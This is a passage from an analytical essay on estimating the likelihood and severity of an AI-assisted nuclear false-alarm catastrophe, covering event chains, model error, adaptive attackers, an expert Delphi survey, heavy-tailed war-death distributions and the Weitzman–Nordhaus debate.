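| Leaders order a launch | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The resulting attack kills over one million people | 0.5 | 1 |
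| All five steps | 0.05% | 1.6% |

On the UK bands, 0.05% is a 1 and 1.6% is a 3. Doubling one step doubles the total, so doubling all five multiplies it by 32. Yet few people could say with confidence whether leaders would launch on 10% or 20% of such warnings. (For a similar step in calm times, Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms used an average of one in three.)

Doubling every step is a harsh test because it assumes that all the errors go the same way. If each estimate is equally likely to be half or double the true value, and the errors are unrelated, some of them cancel out, and the combined estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about $2^{\sqrt{5}}$, or 4.7. That is still almost a whole UK level. If an assessor is generally too optimistic or too pessimistic, the errors cancel less because the same bias affects every row.

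The chain is still worth building because two colleagues who propose 0.05% and 1.6% can go through the rows and find where they disagree. Some rows may also be easier to research than others. A government can find out whether its own warning system uses AI and test how often officers catch a simulated false alarm, but it can't test what a president would do with a warning that seemed real.

### Shared causes and missing routes

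Multiplying the steps is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. For steps $E_1$ to $E_5$, the rule is

$$P(\text{all five})=P(E_1)\,P(E_2\mid E_1)\,P(E_3\mid E_1,E_2)\cdots P(E_5\mid E_1,\dots,E_4)$$

People often estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the results as if the steps were independent. The final estimate can be badly wrong when two steps have a common cause, such as an international crisis.

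Suppose that officers miss one false alarm in ten and that leaders, on average, would launch on one warning in ten. If the two failures were independent, both would happen 1% of the time. But suppose that one alarm in ten comes during a crisis, when officers are rushed and leaders expect an attack, and that each group then fails 70% of the time. In calm periods each fails only one time in thirty. Each group still fails one time in ten overall, but the chance that both fail is

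$$0.1\times0.7^2+0.9\times\left(\tfrac{1}{30}\right)^2=0.05$$

or 5%, which is five times as high. If the officers have missed the error, the alarm probably came during a crisis, so the correct figure for the leaders' row is 0.5 instead of 0.1. With that one change, the chain in the table comes to 0.25%, and the likelihood score goes from 1 to 2.

Technology can also create a common cause, for instance if one AI tool processes both the satellite and the radar data. Occasionally a connection between steps makes disaster less likely, as when officers who have just seen a false alarm are more suspicious of the next alarm.

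The chain also covers only the false alarm and leaves out the other routes, such as intrusions. If four other routes each had a probability of 0.05% and seldom occurred together, the total would be about 0.25%, again enough for a 2. Leaving out a route always makes the total too low, because each route can only add to the probability. (Leaving out a barrier, such as an officer who could have stopped the launch, makes it too high.)

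Nobody has a reliable way to find all the routes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists this among the unsolved problems of assessing the most advanced AI systems, along with capturing how the parts of a risk depend on each other. Engineers can diagram the parts of a power grid and combine their known failure rates. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025), this works poorly for neural networks, because they don't divide neatly into parts and can fail in ways that aren't in any standard diagram.

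### The chance that the estimate itself is wrong

A careful assessor will correct the flaws that somebody notices, but others may remain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The chance that it isn't sound is the model error. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $S$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

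$$P(X)=P(X\mid S)\,P(S)+P(X\mid \text{not }S)\,P(\text{not }S)$$

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

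The same thing happens at the probabilities that matter for the nuclear warning scenario. Suppose that an event chain gives a risk of 0.1%, but that there is a 5% chance that the chain is unsound, in which case the risk is 5%. The total is

$$0.95\times0.1\%+0.05\times5\%=0.095\%+0.25\%=0.345\%$$

This moves the score from 1 to 2, and 72% of the total comes from the error term. The result therefore depends on the risk if the chain is unsound, which is the hardest input to estimate. If that risk were 1% instead of 5%, the total would be 0.145% and the score would stay at 1. The risk would have to be at least 2.1% for a score of 2. The historical record gives only a rough estimate of it, because the record covers nuclear attacks of every kind.

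A 5% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. A paper can also have a serious error and never be retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time when administering drugs, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors.

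To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into its background theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. For the event chain, the theory might be that leaders launch only when they believe a warning, the model is the list of five steps, and the calculation is the multiplication of their probabilities. If the theory has a 99% chance of being good enough, the model has a 97% chance given the theory, and the arithmetic has a 99% chance of being right, all three hold about 95% of the time. Checking the arithmetic for such a short chain takes a minute, so the model deserves most of the attention.

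When an argument gives an extremely low probability, doubt about the argument pushes the estimate up, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, for risks in general, a flawed argument could just as easily have made the risk look too high. For a scenario near the middle of the scale, doubt can lower the estimate. If an event chain gave 20%, the same doubts would bring the total down to about 19%.

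Using independent methods can reduce the problem, though it never goes away because every argument might be flawed. If two independent methods both give 0.1% and each has a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. Assuming that the 0.1% is right whenever at least one method is sound, the total falls from 0.345% to about 0.11%. However, methods are often less independent than they look. Barrett and colleagues' estimate, for example, uses Hellman's crisis rate.

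Model error matters most when someone offers a tiny probability as reassurance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in connection with the dangers of physics experiments. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to justify that much confidence. The same is true of a nuclear risk assessment that multiplies fifteen small numbers to get one in a trillion.

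### Attackers who respond to defences

Nobody is trying to make the steps in the false alarm chain happen, whereas people who deliberately misuse AI can study the defences, wait for a good moment and change their plans. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends partly on what the defender does, and can change as soon as the defender acts on an estimate of it.

American homeland security officials often split the risk of an attack into threat (the probability that someone attacks), vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the harm it does). According to *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience*, they do this partly because attack probabilities are hard to estimate, since there is little historical data and future attackers may not resemble past ones. Several methods multiply the three parts, but Cox (2008) argues in *Some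 Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that this can lead officials to spend money in the wrong places.

The formula fails partly because it ignores connections between its three parts. For example, an intruder might want to break into a satellite link that carries warning data. In half of all weeks, engineers are updating the link and an attempt would succeed 90% of the time. In the other weeks, an attempt would succeed 10% of the time. The intruder knows the schedule, so he tries in 20% of the easy weeks and never in the hard ones. The average threat is 10% and the average vulnerability is 50%, so their product is 5% a week. The real chance of a break-in is 9% a week, because every attempt comes when the link is weak. A second system with a constant threat of 10% and a constant vulnerability of 60% has a product of 6%. If the two break-ins would do equal harm, the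 formula ranks the second system above the satellite link, although the link is the greater risk.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that publishing a ranking can even make it wrong. Suppose a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the list avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail, so he chooses the third. A different attacker might trust the defender's judgment and choose the attack rated most likely to succeed, which would make the ranking correct whichever attack it put first.

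Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can strike either of two targets, such as port cities. An attack has a 30% chance of success on the harder target and a 60% chance on the easier one. A successful attack kills one million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either target. The table gives the expected deaths.

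| What the attacker can find out in advance | Protect the harder target | Protect the easier target | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on the easier target would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either attack would work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker can't learn anything, he attacks the easier target, and the defender should concentrate protection there. If he can find out whether that attack would work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it wouldn't and turns to the other target, so light protection for both is better. (In the bottom row, he chooses the harder target if both attacks would work.) The defender's experts can be right about the 30% and the 60% and still recommend the wrong defence if they ignore what the attacker might learn.

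When the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Here that is light protection for both targets, with at most 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000 for protecting only the easier target. In a related proposal quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox suggests that the defender work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence with those responses in mind.

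In the paper that Brown and Cox criticized, Ezell and his co-authors had argued that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, so estimates about terrorists don't differ fundamentally from estimates about earthquakes or machines. In a letter defending the standard approach against the criticism, Ezell added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that small invented examples don't prove that the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of information they don't have, and that one small counterexample can disprove a general claim.

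A probability can take an intelligent opponent into account, and Brown and Cox do this themselves when they give the attacker a 40% chance of switching targets. Their examples show that the three-part formula can give the wrong ranking. But a two-target example doesn't show that anyone could model what a hostile state knows about a nuclear command system, so Ezell has a point about scale.

In the nuclear warning scenario, there is good reason to separate accidental routes from deliberate ones, because a likelihood score of 1 could make an intrusion more likely if it leads a government to neglect its defences and an attacker notices. The score has no such effect on false alarms caused by a faulty AI tool. The estimate for intrusions should therefore state which defences it assumes, and the assessor should revise it when those defences change. For example, if engineers secure the satellite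 link, some attackers may target the power supply instead.

AI agents make accidents and attacks harder to tell apart, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Wisakanto and colleagues had warned in 2025 that an AI system might discover and exploit ways to fail that its designers didn't know about. Failure rates from ordinary machinery are a poor guide to such systems.

### Quantitative models of AI risk

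Researchers have recently tried to make these estimates more structured, many of them starting from probabilistic risk assessment. This method became prominent in the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core. It combines event chains like the one above, which follow a fault forward to its results, with fault trees, which work back from a disaster to its causes.

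Wisakanto and colleagues' 2025 framework adapts this method to AI. Assessors start with a system's features, such as its capabilities, knowledge and available tools, and trace the steps by which each could lead to harm in society. They estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. For new or very rare dangers, the framework uses broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact probabilities.

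Bands of this width suggest less false precision than a figure like 0.345%, but they don't remove the uncertainty. The two versions of the five-step chain gave 0.05% and 1.6%, which fall on either side of the 0.1% to 1% band. The written assumptions may help more, because a reader can see that the low figure depends on, say, a 10% chance that officers miss the error.

Other researchers have built models of specific kinds of misuse. Ziosi and colleagues describe a framework by Murray and others for estimating how much AI adds to a risk. The modellers choose representative scenarios and break each one into steps. They estimate the risk without AI, use test results and other indicators to judge how much AI changes each step, and combine these estimates. Researchers have applied the framework to nine cybersecurity risks. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly identify the most expensive steps in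 an attack and estimate how much AI lowers their cost.

For the nuclear warning scenario, which covers attacks to which an AI tool contributes, the most useful addition is a comparison with a world without AI. Warning systems raised false alarms long before modern AI. The chain of events for the AI tool gives a 0.05% risk of a mistaken launch. If the same chain with human analysts and older software gave 0.04%, replacing them with the tool would add only 0.01 percentage points. An organisation deciding whether to oppose the tool needs to know both the total risk and the increase.

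Cyberattacks are much easier to model this way than nuclear war. They happen every day, so modellers can compare their inputs with real cases. Companies can also test how well an AI system performs the individual steps. Nobody has comparable data on leaders who receive a false nuclear warning. Ziosi and colleagues note that when historical data are scarce, modellers may have to rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from specialists. They add that researchers have barely studied how well this works for advanced AI.

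The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't require numbers either. Companies can express a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and one of the code's examples is a matrix entry with an "unlikely" probability and a "high" impact. A company could therefore satisfy this part of the code with a rating much like a 5 for severity and a 2 for likelihood.

### What 272 experts expect from AI

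*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from MIT and the University of Queensland, is the largest recent attempt to elicit probabilities for different AI risks. The researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

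For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" gave that outcome a 20% chance. Unlike a single severity score, this method lets an expert say that a risk will probably do moderate harm but might kill millions. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 84 of them claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks.

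They answered once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24. The table shows the averages for four of the risks that the experts considered most severe.

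| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, describes how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. It doesn't measure how far the experts as a group might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

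The drop from 21% to 12% is weak evidence about what safety measures can achieve. The researchers deliberately kept their description of the measures short, so one expert may have imagined strict rules for AI companies and another a few voluntary tests. The researchers also didn't ask the experts which measures would work.

### Why a category can be a 4 and a scenario inside it a 2

On the UK bands, both 21% and 12% are a 4 for likelihood. These estimates are for a much broader question than the likelihood of the nuclear warning scenario, so they don't justify raising that scenario from a 2 to a 4.

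The category covers cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, conventional explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A catastrophe in any of these areas counts, as does almost any kind of catastrophic harm, because the scale covers ten kinds, including physical harm, financial loss and damage to democracy. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would financial losses of over $100 billion with no deaths. According to the instructions published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts were to use the highest level that any kind of harm might reach.

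To get from the category to a nuclear attack, we would have to multiply by the share of these catastrophes that kill over a million people and then by the share of those that are nuclear attacks. If the shares were one in five and one in ten, the 21% would become

$$0.21\times0.2\times0.1=0.42\%$$

which is a 2. Starting from 12% gives 0.24%, also a 2. These shares are invented, and the study gives no way of estimating them. But they show that an expert can give the whole category a 4 and the nuclear part of it a 2 without any contradiction.

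The 21% isn't a strict upper limit for the nuclear warning scenario, because part of the scenario falls outside the category. The study's definition of weapons and cyberattacks covers people who use AI to attack or to develop weapons. A warning tool that mistakes sunlight for a missile seems to belong in a different category, for AI that fails to work reliably. An organisation that took its likelihood estimate from a single category would therefore count intrusions but leave out false alarms.

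Adding up the categories' likelihoods would also be wrong, because one catastrophe could count under several categories. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from their 18 separate figures that the experts think at least one catastrophe is very likely, because nobody asked the experts that question.

### How the choice of experts and the question change the answer

People who study AI risks aren't necessarily good at forecasting them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose participants for their knowledge of AI, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, usually without training in the subject.

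The Forecasting Research Institute brought specialists and superforecasters together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and published the results in 2023. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasters in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, and the tournament and a related study produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks is at least 60 times as high as the 2030 estimates.

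Much of that difference comes from the definitions. A catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people in the tournament, but in the Delphi study it had to cause one million deaths or one of several other kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues also compared their estimates with those on a forecasting platform for a more similar question, whether AI would cause a thousand deaths or $200 billion in losses, and found them within a factor of ten of each other. That is closer agreement, but a factor of ten can still move a risk by one or two UK levels.

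The gap between specialists and superforecasters has reasonable explanations that favour either side. Specialists may know about dangers that outsiders haven't noticed, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to enter the field and to volunteer for a survey about its risks. For the nuclear warning scenario, a specialist in AI may also know little about how leaders behave in a crisis. Specialists in politics may not help much either, since Brown and Cox cite Tetlock's research as showing that expert predictions of what nations and leaders will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Superforecasters have better records, but on questions that get an answer within months or years, and nobody has a record of correctly predicting events that happen once in several centuries.

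The form of the question can also distort small probabilities. An expert with no opinion who spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels would give catastrophe a 20% chance, which is close to the average for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave many other risks much lower figures, so this doesn't show that they were guessing. But someone with five boxes to fill may feel they should put a few points in each, and one point on "catastrophic" is 1%, the top of the UK band for a 2. Experts could enter smaller numbers (one mentions leaving two levels at 0.1%), but they had to decide to do so.

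Averaging adds to the effect. Suppose 75 experts give catastrophe a 2% chance and 25 give it a 78% chance. The average is 21%, a 4 on the UK bands, while the median is 2%, a 3. Saeri and colleagues reported averages, and they say the experts differed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. An average is a sensible summary for some purposes because it gives weight to the worried minority, but a reader who sees only the 21% may think most experts put the chance near that figure.

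Some participants also seem to have answered a different question from the one on the final scale. One wrote that cyberattacks already do more damage each year than the "catastrophic" level, which the participant took to be $20 billion. The researchers had started with a threshold of $10 billion and raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some existing risks already exceeded the lower figure. An expert who believed that a catastrophe was already happening every year would have to give a high probability to be consistent, but that answer is not evidence about the chance of a million deaths.

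An organisation that wants a likelihood for the nuclear warning scenario would therefore do better to ask about it directly, specifying the period, the death toll and the AI tool's role. Participants should be able to answer in odds such as one in 500 or one in 10,000, with familiar risks of similar size shown for comparison. They should also estimate the probability of each step in the chain. Someone who answers 3% for the whole scenario, but whose estimates for the steps multiply to 0.05%, can then decide which to change. The group should include people who know nuclear command systems, people who know AI and people with good forecasting records. The register should show the range of their answers as well as the median.

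## Why a severe but unlikely scenario can deserve priority

Suppose the specialists' median estimate for the nuclear warning scenario is 0.45% over five years, the middle of the UK band for a 2. There are good reasons to rank the scenario higher than a reader of the register would, though some are easy to overstate. The reader would probably put it below disasters with a likelihood of 3 or 4.

### When the mean likelihood is higher than the median

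The spread of the estimates matters as well as the median. Say the specialists are 90% sure that the true figure is within a factor of ten of 0.45%, which means between 0.045% and 4.5%. A common way to describe this kind of uncertainty is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the likelihood follows a bell curve. Its mean is

$$\text{mean}=m\,e^{\sigma^2/2},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\ln 10}{1.645}\approx 1.40$$

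where $m$ is the median and $\sigma$ measures the spread. (In a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre.) With a median of 0.45%, the mean is about 1.2%, which is a 3 on the UK bands. The mean is higher because the top of the range is about four percentage points above the median, while the bottom is only 0.4 points below it.

For a decision about a single five-year period, the mean is the right number to use. A simpler case shows why. An assessor thinks there is a 75% chance that the likelihood is 0.2% and a 25% chance that it is 4.2%. The probability of an attack is then

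$$0.75\times0.2\%+0.25\times4.2\%=1.2\%$$

Anyone who sold insurance against the attack at a price based on the assessor's favoured figure of 0.2% would expect to lose money, because expected loss is proportional to probability and so also depends on the mean. The median is useful for a different purpose, since it is as likely to be too high as too low. In the lognormal case, the mean of 1.2% doesn't exaggerate the danger, even though there is a 76% chance that the true figure is below it, because the remaining 24% includes much higher likelihoods.

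A better objection is that the mean rises as the specialists become less certain. If they were sure to within a factor of three, the mean would be 0.56% and the score would stay at 2. If they were sure only to within a factor of thirty, the mean would be 3.8%. Somebody who wanted a higher score could get one by claiming to know less. The specialists should therefore have to defend the top of their range as carefully as the median. An assessor who has already allowed for model error shouldn't widen the range again for the same doubt.

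### Death tolls with a heavy tail

Severity is uncertain too, and here the gap between the typical case and the average can be much larger. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare but not nearly as rare as they would be under a bell curve. The standard example is a power law. Applied to attacks that kill at least one million people, it gives the probability that the death toll $X$ exceeds $x$ million as

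$$P(X>x)=x^{-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the average death toll is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ million, which comes to 3 million at an exponent of 1.5 and 11 million at 1.1. The median is below 2 million in both cases.

At a likelihood of 0.45%, the two power laws raise the expected loss from the earlier figure of 4,500 deaths to 13,500 and 49,500. A severity score that treats the scenario as "a million deaths" therefore leaves out two-thirds of the expected loss in the first case and ten-elevenths in the second. At an exponent of 1.1, only 8% of these attacks kill more than ten million people, but they account for 79% of the expected loss. (All of them score 5 in the open-ended top severity level.)

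A pure power law allows death tolls larger than the world's population, so the table counts any toll above a given limit as equal to that limit before taking the average. The bottom two rows use exponents close to those researchers have found for wars.

| Tail exponent | Limit of 100 million | Limit of 1 billion | Limit of 8 billion | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.8 million | 2.9 million | 3.0 million | 3 million |
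| 1.1 | 4.7 million | 6.0 million | 6.9 million | 11 million |
| 0.67 | 12 million | 28 million | 57 million | infinite |
| 0.53 | 17 million | 54 million | 144 million | infinite |

Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that war deaths follow a power law. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle, and found that a power law fits the 51 largest well. The paper gives an exponent of 1.53 for the density, which describes the probability of each particular death toll. The tail exponent is always one lower, so here it is 0.53, which belongs in the bottom row of the table. Mistaking 1.53 for the tail exponent would give an average of about 3 million instead of an infinite one.

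Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a longer record of 565 conflicts since the first century and counted civilians as well as soldiers. Their results imply a tail exponent of about 0.67. They scaled each death toll to the world population of 2015 and set that population as the upper limit. The conflicts in their data with more than one million deaths killed 39.5 million people on average, but they estimate the true average at 65.5 million. With a tail this heavy, a few enormous wars account for much of the average, and even 2,000 years of history may not contain enough of them to estimate it reliably.

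By these standards, exponents of 1.5 and 1.1 are cautious. But other curves fit the same data. *How bad could a war get*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews six papers and a book that fitted power laws to war deaths. The post reports density exponents from 1.35 to 1.74, all of which imply an infinite average death toll unless the toll has an upper limit. Only two of the seven works included tests of other distributions, which also fit well in both cases.

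Estimates of the most extreme outcomes depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. In *Can a war cause human extinction*, Vasco fitted curves to the deadliest tenth of years, measured by combatant deaths as a share of the world population. A power law matched the data almost perfectly and gave a 0.0122% yearly chance of a war that kills everyone. A related but more flexible curve matched the data very slightly better and gave a chance of zero.

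This dispute is again about whether to use the mean or the median. Vasco tried 111 types of distribution and took the median result, a yearly extinction risk of about six in 100 trillion. Stephen Clare, who co-wrote the earlier post, objected that this would mean one such war in 15 trillion years, which he found hard to believe of a world with more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. He preferred some form of mean. Vasco answered that a mean can depend on a single bad model. If 33 models give almost no risk and a 34th gives 0.02% a year, the mean comes almost entirely from the 34th.

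Vasco is right that an unchecked model shouldn't get the same weight as the others just because someone included it. But a median gives it almost no influence even if it is the most plausible of the 34. It would be better to judge how much weight each model deserves and take the weighted mean, which Vasco agrees would be ideal.

Researchers also dispute whether large wars have become rarer, and there have been too few large wars to settle the question. Clauset counts only five wars with more than 26,625 battle deaths between 1940 and 2003. In his simulations, a period at least this quiet occurs 62% of the time even when the risk of war is constant. The pattern would have to last about another century before anyone could distinguish it from luck. According to *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), Cunen, Hjort and Nygård analysed the same 95 wars in 2020 and estimated that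 the distribution of deaths changed around 1950. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) finds possible changes at dates from 1840 to 1994, depending on the dataset and on whether the analysis adjusts for population.

Research on how wars grow gives some independent support for heavy tails. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examined yearly deaths within conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Fighting could become ten or even a hundred times deadlier from one year to the next, and decreases of that size were about as common as increases. Civil wars tended to calm down once they became very large, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. A model built from these yearly changes reproduced the sizes of wars over the past 200 years, while models without escalation produced too few large wars.

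None of this evidence comes from a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Such a war might last hours instead of years, and its death toll would depend on how many warheads survive, what they hit and whether leaders stop after the first exchange. The toll might be either small or enormous, with little in between, and a power law would then describe it badly. The main conclusion would still hold, because it requires only a modest chance of a very large war. In the earlier example, where a war that killed 2 million people had a 10% chance of growing into one that killed 100 million, the average toll was 11.8 million, close to the figure for an exponent of 1.1.

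### Weitzman's argument and Nordhaus's reply

Economists have disagreed about how much unlikely catastrophes should influence policy, mainly when discussing climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that such catastrophes could dominate cost-benefit analysis, the standard method of comparing a policy's costs with its benefits.

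His argument begins with how little we can learn about extreme outcomes from past data. The harm might follow a thin-tailed curve if we knew exactly how sensitive the climate was, but we don't, and averaging over the possible sensitivities makes the tail heavier. Economists also usually assume that losing a given amount hurts more the poorer people already are, with no limit as their consumption approaches zero. If the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, the expected loss is infinite. Taken literally, this result, known as the dismal theorem, implies that people should pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

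Weitzman avoided recommending infinite spending by giving the survival of civilisation a very large but finite value, modelled on the sums that governments use to value a reduced risk of death. The result then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows, and on how far into the tail the analyst looks. His rough figures were a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called them "wildly uncertain".

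Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a heavy tail isn't enough for an infinite loss. He simplified the theorem by supposing that the probability of a very low level of consumption $c$ is proportional to $c^k$ and that the harm at that level is proportional to $c^{1-r}$, where $r$ measures how much people dislike extreme poverty. The expected loss near zero consumption is finite only if

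$$k+2>r$$

With $k=1.5$ and $r=2.5$ it is finite, but with $k=1$ and $r=3.5$ it isn't. The theorem therefore holds only with a very heavy tail, a very strong dislike of extreme poverty, or some combination of the two. Nordhaus looked at past collapses in consumption and found no tail heavy enough.

He also thought the assumption of unlimited harm led to absurd choices. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumption, the world should pay even if the chance of impact were one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. In practice, societies accept a tiny risk of disaster when removing it would be ruinous.

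Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity, and Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. In the nuclear warning scenario, no attack can kill more than about eight billion people, so the expected number of deaths is finite. But most of a finite expected loss can still come from the tail, as Nordhaus accepts. His test is to include increasingly rare outcomes and see whether the answer stabilizes. In the table above, the average hardly changes beyond 100 million deaths at an exponent of 1.5, but it is still rising at a billion at an exponent of 0.53.

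Nordhaus also makes an argument that matters more for a risk register, which is that tail risk should influence the choice of a policy only if the policy can reduce it. Extra hospital beds might save lives after a single nuclear strike but would make little difference in a full-scale war, so the largest wars are a weak reason to pay for them. A procedure that gives officers time to expose a false alarm could prevent both small and large wars, so its benefits include the harm avoided in even the largest wars.

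### Risk that accumulates

A five-year period also makes a lasting danger look small. By the earlier formula for converting periods, a 0.5% chance of an attack every five years becomes about 4.9% over fifty years, but a register that starts afresh every five years could show a 2 each time.

The accumulation of risk over time is a good answer to someone who says the attack won't happen, but it doesn't raise the scenario's ranking, because other risks accumulate too. In the earlier comparison, the nuclear warning scenario had an expected loss of 4,500 deaths and the smaller, more probable disaster had 1,100. Over fifty years both figures grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. Accumulation matters more when choosing between temporary and permanent measures. A safeguard that halves the risk for five years lowers the chance of an attack by 0.25 percentage points, while one that does so for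 fifty years lowers it from 4.9% to 2.5%.

The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely when both the AI tools and the people using them are changing. When the likelihood is uncertain, putting its mean into the formula overstates the fifty-year risk. The mean of 1.2% gives 11.4%, but the correct figure for the lognormal estimate is about 9.5%, because all ten periods share the same unknown likelihood. If that likelihood is high, much of the extra risk consists of second and third attacks, which don't raise the chance of having at least one. The correct method is to calculate the fifty-year risk for each possible likelihood and then take the mean of the results.

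### Mistakes that nobody can correct in time

Organisations usually learn which safeguards work by seeing which ones fail. A bank that approves a weak fraud filter will see the losses within weeks and can replace the filter. With a rare catastrophe, there may be no clear sign of a mistake until the catastrophe happens.

Suppose a safeguard would prevent every attack of the kind in the nuclear warning scenario, but a government waits for the first attack before adopting it. With a 0.5% chance of an attack every five years, and at most one attack per period, the expected number of attacks over fifty years is 0.05. Attacks after the first account for only 0.0011 of that 0.05, so waiting gives up 98% of the benefit. If the harm happened once a week instead, there would be 2,600 events in the same fifty years, and waiting for the first would give up almost none of the benefit.

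A period without an attack is weak evidence that a policy is sound. If a new AI tool doubled the five-year risk of an attack from 0.5% to 1%, the chance of fifty years without one would drop only from 95% to 90%, so the officials who allowed the increase could retire without ever seeing an attack.

Nobody could correct a mistaken policy after an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, report that some researchers therefore argue for preventing unlikely, extreme scenarios alongside work on present harms. Survivors of an attack that killed one million people could learn from it, as governments learned from Hiroshima, so the argument applies in full only to the most extreme scenarios.

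People can also learn something before a disaster, since false alarms and exercises test some of the safeguards. Precautions can be hard to reverse too. A government that dismantled an old early-warning system to install a safer one might be unable to rebuild it if the new one worked poorly. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to act before the first disaster and to prefer measures that can be undone.

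### Is the probability too small to take seriously?

Multiplying tiny probabilities by vast harms can lead to strange conclusions. Suppose someone claims that a billion lives depend on your giving him ten dollars. If there is a one-in-100-million chance that he is telling the truth, paying him saves ten lives in expectation. Most people would still refuse. Nordhaus makes a similar point about governments with his asteroid example.

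This worry has little force at a likelihood of 0.2% to 1%, because organisations already insure against risks below 1%, such as fire. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) notes that climate scientists use "extremely unlikely" for anything from 0 to 5%, and that most of the risks people insure against fall in that range, such as a car crash or early death in any given year.

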